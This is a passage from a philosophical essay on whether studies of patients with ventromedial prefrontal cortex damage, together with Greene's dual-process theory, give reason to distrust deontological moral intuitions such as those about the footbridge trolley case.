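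The VMPFC patients were as willing as the comparison groups to work for themselves, but less willing to work for the other person. Their odds of choosing to work for that person were about a third of the healthy group's and a quarter of the other brain-damaged group's. When they did agree to work, they squeezed hard enough 95% of the time for themselves but only 87% of the time for the other person. Healthy participants succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases.

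Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help. Among the VMPFC patients, those with damage farther to the side were more willing to help than the rest, though not necessarily more generous than healthy people. The 2007 study had only six patients, too few to separate these effects, and averaging across patients with VMPFC damage may hide them.

Much of the same team then studied how people learn to help. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) had 28 VMPFC patients choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which earned points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points became money for the participant or for another person, or had no value to anyone. Compared with both control groups, the patients were less accurate when another person benefited than when no one did. Greater selfishness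 alone does not explain this, because the patients also lacked the usual advantage in learning to reward themselves. On a questionnaire, they rated their own empathy about as highly as the other groups did.

In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) expected 13 VMPFC patients in Iowa to avoid empathy. Before each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. The groups also did not differ on a second task, in which participants could focus on another person's reaction or their own. With 13 patients, seven of whom had damage on only one side, the study could have missed a moderate loss of motivation.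 Choosing what to focus on also requires little of participants and helps no one.

These results are compatible if the patients are willing to consider other people's feelings but are less motivated to act on them. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this reading. Participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played the Ultimatum Game. Comparison participants offered more money to partners they believed were suffering, but VMPFC patients did not. None of this suggests that VMPFC damage makes people care more about strangers. The patients' reduced helping fits Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's account particularly well, since a loss of compassion should reduce both helping and reluctance to harm. Greene's explanation concerns the aversion to causing harm, so it makes no clear prediction about squeezing a handle for someone else. To connect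 the two kinds of behavior, researchers would have to show that the patients who help least also endorse the most sacrifices.

### Is dual-process theory testable?

The evidence from healthy people also has problems. Greene's 2001 study found that people took longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie (2009) reanalyzed the reaction times and found that this difference appeared only because of scenarios in which the harm had no good utilitarian justification. People rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for rejections. In scenarios with a real conflict, approving took no longer than rejecting.

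Greene accepted that the original reaction times did not support the theory, but denied that this refuted it. McGuire and colleagues had also criticized the division into personal and impersonal scenarios. Greene answered that the theory does not depend on this division, because people may have an emotional reaction to pushing the man even if researchers have misidentified the feature that causes it. He also cited a 2008 experiment in which he and his colleagues had participants do an extra mental task while judging high-conflict dilemmas. The task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones, as the theory predicts if only utilitarian judgments need controlled reasoning.

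Greene's reply also relies on the 2007 patients, who he says made about five times more utilitarian judgments than the comparison groups. He mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of judgments. The patients endorsed the high-conflict harms only about twice as often as the comparison groups.

Greene conceded that it remained unclear why utilitarian judgments don't take longer, if they require overriding a feeling. In the 2008 data, they did take longer among people who seldom made them, but people who made them often gave utilitarian answers faster than deontological ones when they had no extra task. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up these people's judgments, and left the question to future research.

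Quinlan and Cohen argue that no result could falsify dual-process theory, partly because of additions like this and partly because researchers assume the theory when they classify the answers. To treat every yes as the product of utilitarian reasoning and every no as the product of emotion, researchers must assume that no other process is at work, that each process always favors the same answer, and that neither makes mistakes. Someone who answers at random, or who tries to maximize welfare but miscalculates, would be misclassified. The theory also does not specify how the two processes compete, so it predicts only the direction of an effect. This lets its supporters reinterpret brain scans that don't fit. In the 2004 scans, for example, activity in a region associated with emotion accompanied utilitarian answers, and Greene's team responded by softening the contrast between cognition and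 emotion.

Their criticism applies more strongly to the brain scans than to the patient studies. Koenigs and colleagues stated in advance what they expected if emotion helps cause moral judgments, and it would have counted against Greene's theory if the patients had answered normally or refused more often than other people. But Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's account predicts the same answers, so the result does not favor two competing processes over one combined sentiment. The criticism applies more strongly to the later view that the VMPFC combines signals, because Greene adopted it after the patient results were known and it does not by itself predict them.

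## Does the finding give a reason to distrust deontological intuitions?

Greene thinks people should trust deontological intuitions less once they know what produces them. This is a debunking argument, which tries to weaken a belief by showing that an unreliable process produced it. The VMPFC patients are evidence about which process produces the intuitions, but the argument also needs evidence that this process is unreliable, which the patients don't provide.

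### Greene's argument

Greene made the case in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). Two critics, Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, and Richard Dean (2010), in *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?*, lay out his reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

1. Emotional responses produce typical deontological judgments.
2. Controlled reasoning produces typical utilitarian judgments.
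3. The emotional responses depend on whether a harm is personal or impersonal.
4. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
5. So typical deontological judgments depend on something morally irrelevant, and we should not trust them.
6. Deontological theories mostly rationalize these judgments, so we should not trust the theories either.

Greene explains our sensitivity to personal harm as a product of evolution. Early humans lived in small groups and had no way to save distant strangers by making a small sacrifice. A strong aversion to attacking a companion helped them cooperate and pass on their genes, but that doesn't make it a guide to moral truth.

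The philosopher Peter Singer had argued much the same in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He saw no moral significance in whether someone kills by a method that existed a million years ago or by one invented in the last two centuries. Greene had sketched his own version in 2003, so the findings from patients in 2007 strengthened an existing argument.

The findings strengthened the argument by supporting its first premise, that emotion produces deontological judgments. However, Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, mentions an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave people a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and deontological judgments became more common. But dampening arousal in a healthy brain is a much milder change than losing the VMPFC.

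Greene also treats the patients as evidence that utilitarian judgments come from reasoning. In a work in progress, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), he argues that damage to emotion-related brain areas would not make utilitarian judgments more common if they were as intuitive as deontological ones. This doesn't follow, because the damage could remove the intuition that pushing a man to his death is wrong and leave the intuition that five lives matter more than one unopposed. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) points out more generally that evidence that deontological answers come from emotion is not evidence that utilitarian ones come from reasoning.

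The evidence from these patients also can't show that deontological theories are rationalizations, although a post on the forum LessWrong used it to ask whether deontological judgments are. Dean objects that the aversion to personal harm doesn't predict what deontologists believe, since their theories also cover lying, promises and much else that involves no direct violence. In one of Greene's impersonal scenarios, you could hire a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and take one of his eyes for you. Most deontologists would forbid this, as did 97% of Greene's participants, even though impersonal scenarios as a class provoked less emotional activity in the scans.

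Greene revised the argument in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014). As Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets it out, the new version has these steps:

1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning mainly supports utilitarian ones.
2. On unfamiliar problems, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.
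3. The footbridge case and others like it are unfamiliar.
4. So in these cases we should distrust the intuitions behind deontological judgments.

Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Automatic responses become reliable only through trial and error, by the person or by earlier generations. Without that experience, Greene says, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were right. He compares the mind to a camera whose automatic settings handle ordinary scenes well but whose manual mode is better for unusual ones.

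This version allows that emotions are usually good guides and doesn't depend on the claim that personal harm is morally irrelevant, but it needs a way to recognize unfamiliar problems. Greene suggests two signs: the problem arises from recent cultural change, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts. The second sign is weak, because persistent disagreement may show that someone's intuition is wrong, but not that inexperience is the reason. People have always disagreed about how harshly to punish criminals, for example, though punishment is a familiar problem. A change in the patients' answers also cannot show whether a problem is unfamiliar or whether reasoning handles it better.

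### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Berker argues that the brain evidence adds nothing to the case against deontology. He starts by rejecting three quick arguments for distrusting deontological intuitions. The first is that they are emotional, but many philosophers think emotions can reveal what matters. The second is that they are mental shortcuts, but we can't call a shortcut faulty unless we already know the right answers. The third is that they evolved for a different environment, but the capacity for utilitarian judgment presumably evolved too.

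The remaining argument is that deontological judgments respond to something morally irrelevant. Berker points out that this argument doesn't depend on the judgments being emotional. If a judgment depends on an irrelevant feature, we should doubt it whether emotion, reasoning or both produced it. The argument therefore depends on which features the judgments respond to and whether those features are morally relevant, and philosophers can settle the question of relevance only by armchair reflection.

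Berker also doubts that the judgments depend on how personal a harm is. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will then crush a bystander. This is direct bodily harm to a particular person, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. If some other feature separates the cases people accept from those they reject, it may seem morally relevant once someone identifies it. Deontologists can also restart the old dispute between the two theories by objecting that utilitarian reasoning ignores something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies.

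Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise that no experiment can establish, but he holds that the science still contributes to the conclusion. His example is research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that these juries sometimes decide unfairly, we need both this research and the moral premise that race should not matter.

For trolley cases, Greene relies on a 2009 experiment in which he and his colleagues gave separate groups different versions of the footbridge case.

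| How the man ends up on the track | Judged it acceptable |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| You open the trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

Touching the man or standing near him made little difference to approval, but using muscular force roughly halved it. Hardly anyone, deontologist or utilitarian, thinks muscular force matters morally in itself, so Greene concludes that people's judgments about these cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

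Greene is right that this research contributes to his argument, since nobody could have learned by reflection alone how strongly muscular force affects people's answers. But that evidence came from a survey, so it does not show that the argument needs brain research. Greene agrees, saying that neuroscience matters to his argument only because it supports dual-process theory, which other kinds of evidence could also support. The 2007 study therefore contributes indirectly, as one of several sources of evidence for a theory that Greene combines with survey results and a moral premise.

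The survey also supports only part of the argument against deontology. More than a third of participants still objected when a distant switch dropped the man, so muscular force can't be the only thing that bothers people. In further experiments, the same team found that people also care whether a victim's death is a means or a side effect, a distinction that many philosophers think is important. If force is irrelevant, people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but they could do so either by accepting the push or by rejecting the trapdoor.

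Greene answers that the inconsistency must come from intuition, because utilitarian reasoning counts lives and the number of lives is the same in every version. That may explain the source of the inconsistency, but a person could still be wrong about the trapdoor because nothing about it triggers an alarm. Greene concedes in his notes that deontological thinking might be generally right but "imperfectly implemented in our intuitions". To go further, he falls back on the camera comparison and the claim about unfamiliar problems.

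Lott thinks that the origin of an intuition is irrelevant even when the intuition is plainly outdated. In Greene's example, a brother and sister who were separated as children fall in love as adults and take precautions against having a child. Greene argues that revulsion at incest evolved to prevent genetic disease, which is not a concern here, so we should not condemn the couple without some other reason. Lott replies that either there is a good reason to condemn them or there isn't, and the evolutionary explanation makes no difference to which is true. This would be convincing if intuitions never counted as evidence. But philosophers regularly reject a moral theory because it has a repugnant implication, and then it matters whether the repugnance would have arisen even if the act were harmless.

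### Are utilitarian answers always the reasoned ones?

Advice to reason more favors utilitarianism only if reasoning tends to lead to utilitarian conclusions. Immanuel Kant held that we must not lie even to prevent a murder, but most people find it obvious that we should. In that case the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, and someone who refuses to lie has to resist an intuition.

In 2012, Kahane and several colleagues tested whether the brain differences seen between utilitarian and deontological answers reflected how intuitive the answers were. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective answers to various dilemmas and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. Besides the usual cases, they included some, such as those about lying to prevent harm, in which the deontological answer was counterintuitive. A separate group then responded to both kinds of dilemma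 in a brain scanner. If Greene is right, approving of the push in the footbridge case and refusing to lie should involve very different processes. According to the group's paper, *On the Wrong Track*, the patterns of brain activity were strikingly similar. The differences that earlier scans had shown between utilitarian and deontological answers came almost entirely from how intuitive the answers were.

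A later study supports the way the team sorted the dilemmas. In *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* (2020), 20 people with this memory disorder and 20 healthy people answered dilemmas of both kinds. Each group chose the intuitive answer more often than chance, whether it was utilitarian or deontological.

Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene replied in 2014 with an experiment that used one of the standard dilemmas and one of Kahane's dilemmas about lying. Some participants first solved math puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, which encourages people to distrust their first reaction. Solving the puzzles first made answers to the standard dilemma more utilitarian but had no overall effect on the lying dilemma. But in both dilemmas, people who did better on the puzzles gave more utilitarian answers.

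On this reply, reflective people might lean toward utilitarian answers even when those answers are intuitive. But the puzzles had no overall effect in the dilemma where the two accounts make different predictions, and people who are good at such puzzles may differ from others in many ways besides how much they reflect. Kahane adds that in the personal dilemmas these studies used, the victim would have died anyway, which means many deontologists would also accept the harm.

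He also doubts that people who approve of the push reason as utilitarians do. When researchers let them say whether the push is required or merely permissible, they almost always say it is merely permissible, whereas a simple utilitarian would say it is required. If they are instead weighing duties against each other, as many deontologists do, evidence that they thought carefully would not specifically favor utilitarianism.

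### Is losing the emotion a gain or a loss?

If the emotion that the patients lack is a bias, losing it should improve their judgment, but the loss should worsen their judgment if the emotion carries information about what matters morally. Antonio Damasio, a co-author of the 2007 study, gave a reason to expect worse judgment. In his somatic marker hypothesis, he proposed that the VMPFC helps people learn bodily feelings that mark options as good or bad, based on how similar choices turned out before.

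Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported evidence for this in 1997. Healthy people playing a card game began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why. VMPFC patients kept choosing badly, some even after they had worked out which decks were worse. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?* (2008), John Allman and James Woodward cite other decisions that people seem to make better by feeling than by deliberate analysis. Berker, who draws on their examples, notes that these were not moral decisions.

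In the card game, the money a player wins or loses shows whether the feeling helped. The footbridge case has no such measure, so we can't call the patients' answers better or worse than other people's without already having a view about whether pushing the man is right. The evidence was supposed to help settle that question.

The patients' lives outside the laboratory don't settle whether we should distrust deontological intuitions either. Many people with this damage make personal decisions that are disastrous by almost any standard, so Berker thinks it awkward to cite them in support of a theory and then urge everyone to judge more as they do. Greene could answer that running a household and keeping a job are familiar problems, and that he expects automatic responses to handle familiar problems well. That is a fair answer, but it also means that the patients' troubles at home are little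 evidence about how to judge the footbridge case.

The patients' answers also don't show what careful reasoning would recommend. *Cold or calculating?* (2013), an imaging study of healthy people, linked a tendency to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers both to enjoyment of effortful thinking and to psychoticism, a trait that includes a lack of empathic concern. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in a brain region involved in guilt and empathy while people gave these answers. People can therefore give the same utilitarian answer because they think more or because they feel less. The patients' damage changed what they feel, so even if thinking harder improves moral judgment, their answers are not examples of that improvement.

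The same inference also gives the opposite result when applied to a different injury. McCormick and colleagues' patients with hippocampal damage endorsed sacrifice about half as often as healthy men. If the VMPFC patients show that deontological judgments come from an emotion people could do without, someone could argue equally well that the hippocampal patients show that utilitarian judgments come from a habit of picturing the future that people could do without. Damage can show that a judgment depends on a process, but this doesn't make the judgment untrustworthy, since arithmetic also depends on healthy brain tissue.

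### Comparing two intuitions

VMPFC damage makes people more lenient about the footbridge push and about failed attempts to harm someone, such as trying to poison a person but using sugar by mistake. Most people condemn both acts. The evidence that emotion contributes is weaker for failed attempts, but if an emotional cause were enough to discredit a judgment, we would have to doubt both condemnations.

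The two intuitions respond to different things. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Greene says that the reaction to the push depends on the harm being active, intended and inflicted by muscular force. Most people think intention matters morally, but few would say the same of muscular force. Condemning the would-be poisoner depends on what the person believed and meant to do, and almost everyone, utilitarians included, thinks that this matters. The view that it matters is also a moral judgment, of the kind Berker says such arguments always need, but hardly anyone disputes it.

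Experience could have trained both reactions. Greene suggests that people learn to recoil from violence much as a rat learns to press a lever. A well-trained rat may keep pressing after it has eaten its fill, because it has attached value to the action itself rather than to the food. Violence nearly always harms the victim and often brings punishment, so people come to feel that violent acts are bad in themselves. In the footbridge case, however, an act of violence is stipulated to have the best possible result. Greene says that the reaction was trained on "bad data" for judging this case, since such cases almost never occur in ordinary life. Many people in ordinary life do try to hurt someone, fail and remain dangerous, so experience prepares us much better to judge the poisoner.

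Greene's diagnosis of the footbridge reaction assumes that the reaction's function is to predict bad consequences. But if pushing the man is wrong because it uses his body without his consent, then experience with ordinary assaults would be good training for recognizing that wrong, since they also violate the victim's body without consent. Greene himself says that what counts as good training depends on the values of the person using the intuition, and that what counts as good data depends on the problem. In his 2010 notes, he claims that his advice about unfamiliar problems holds whatever moral standard we use. But whether the footbridge case is unfamiliar in a relevant way depends on which of its features matter, and deontologists and utilitarians disagree about which ones do.

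We should ask the same questions about the competing judgments. Excusing the poisoner because nobody got hurt makes the verdict depend on which jar the person happened to pick up and ignores a good sign of future danger, so this judgment does worse than the intuition it would replace.

The case for pushing does better, because counting lives gives the same answer for a hand, a pole and a switch. Greene argues that it also needs no training on past pushes, since we start from a goal and work out which action will achieve it. He admits that the goal rests on a basic value claim, for example that it is better for more people to be happy, other things being equal, which almost everyone accepts. To justify the push, though, a utilitarian needs the stronger claim that nothing about how we save the five could outweigh the extra lives. Experience has not tested this claim either, and counting lives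 cannot show whether something else matters. The evidence about muscular force is a reason to give the footbridge intuition somewhat less weight, but not to accept the stronger claim.
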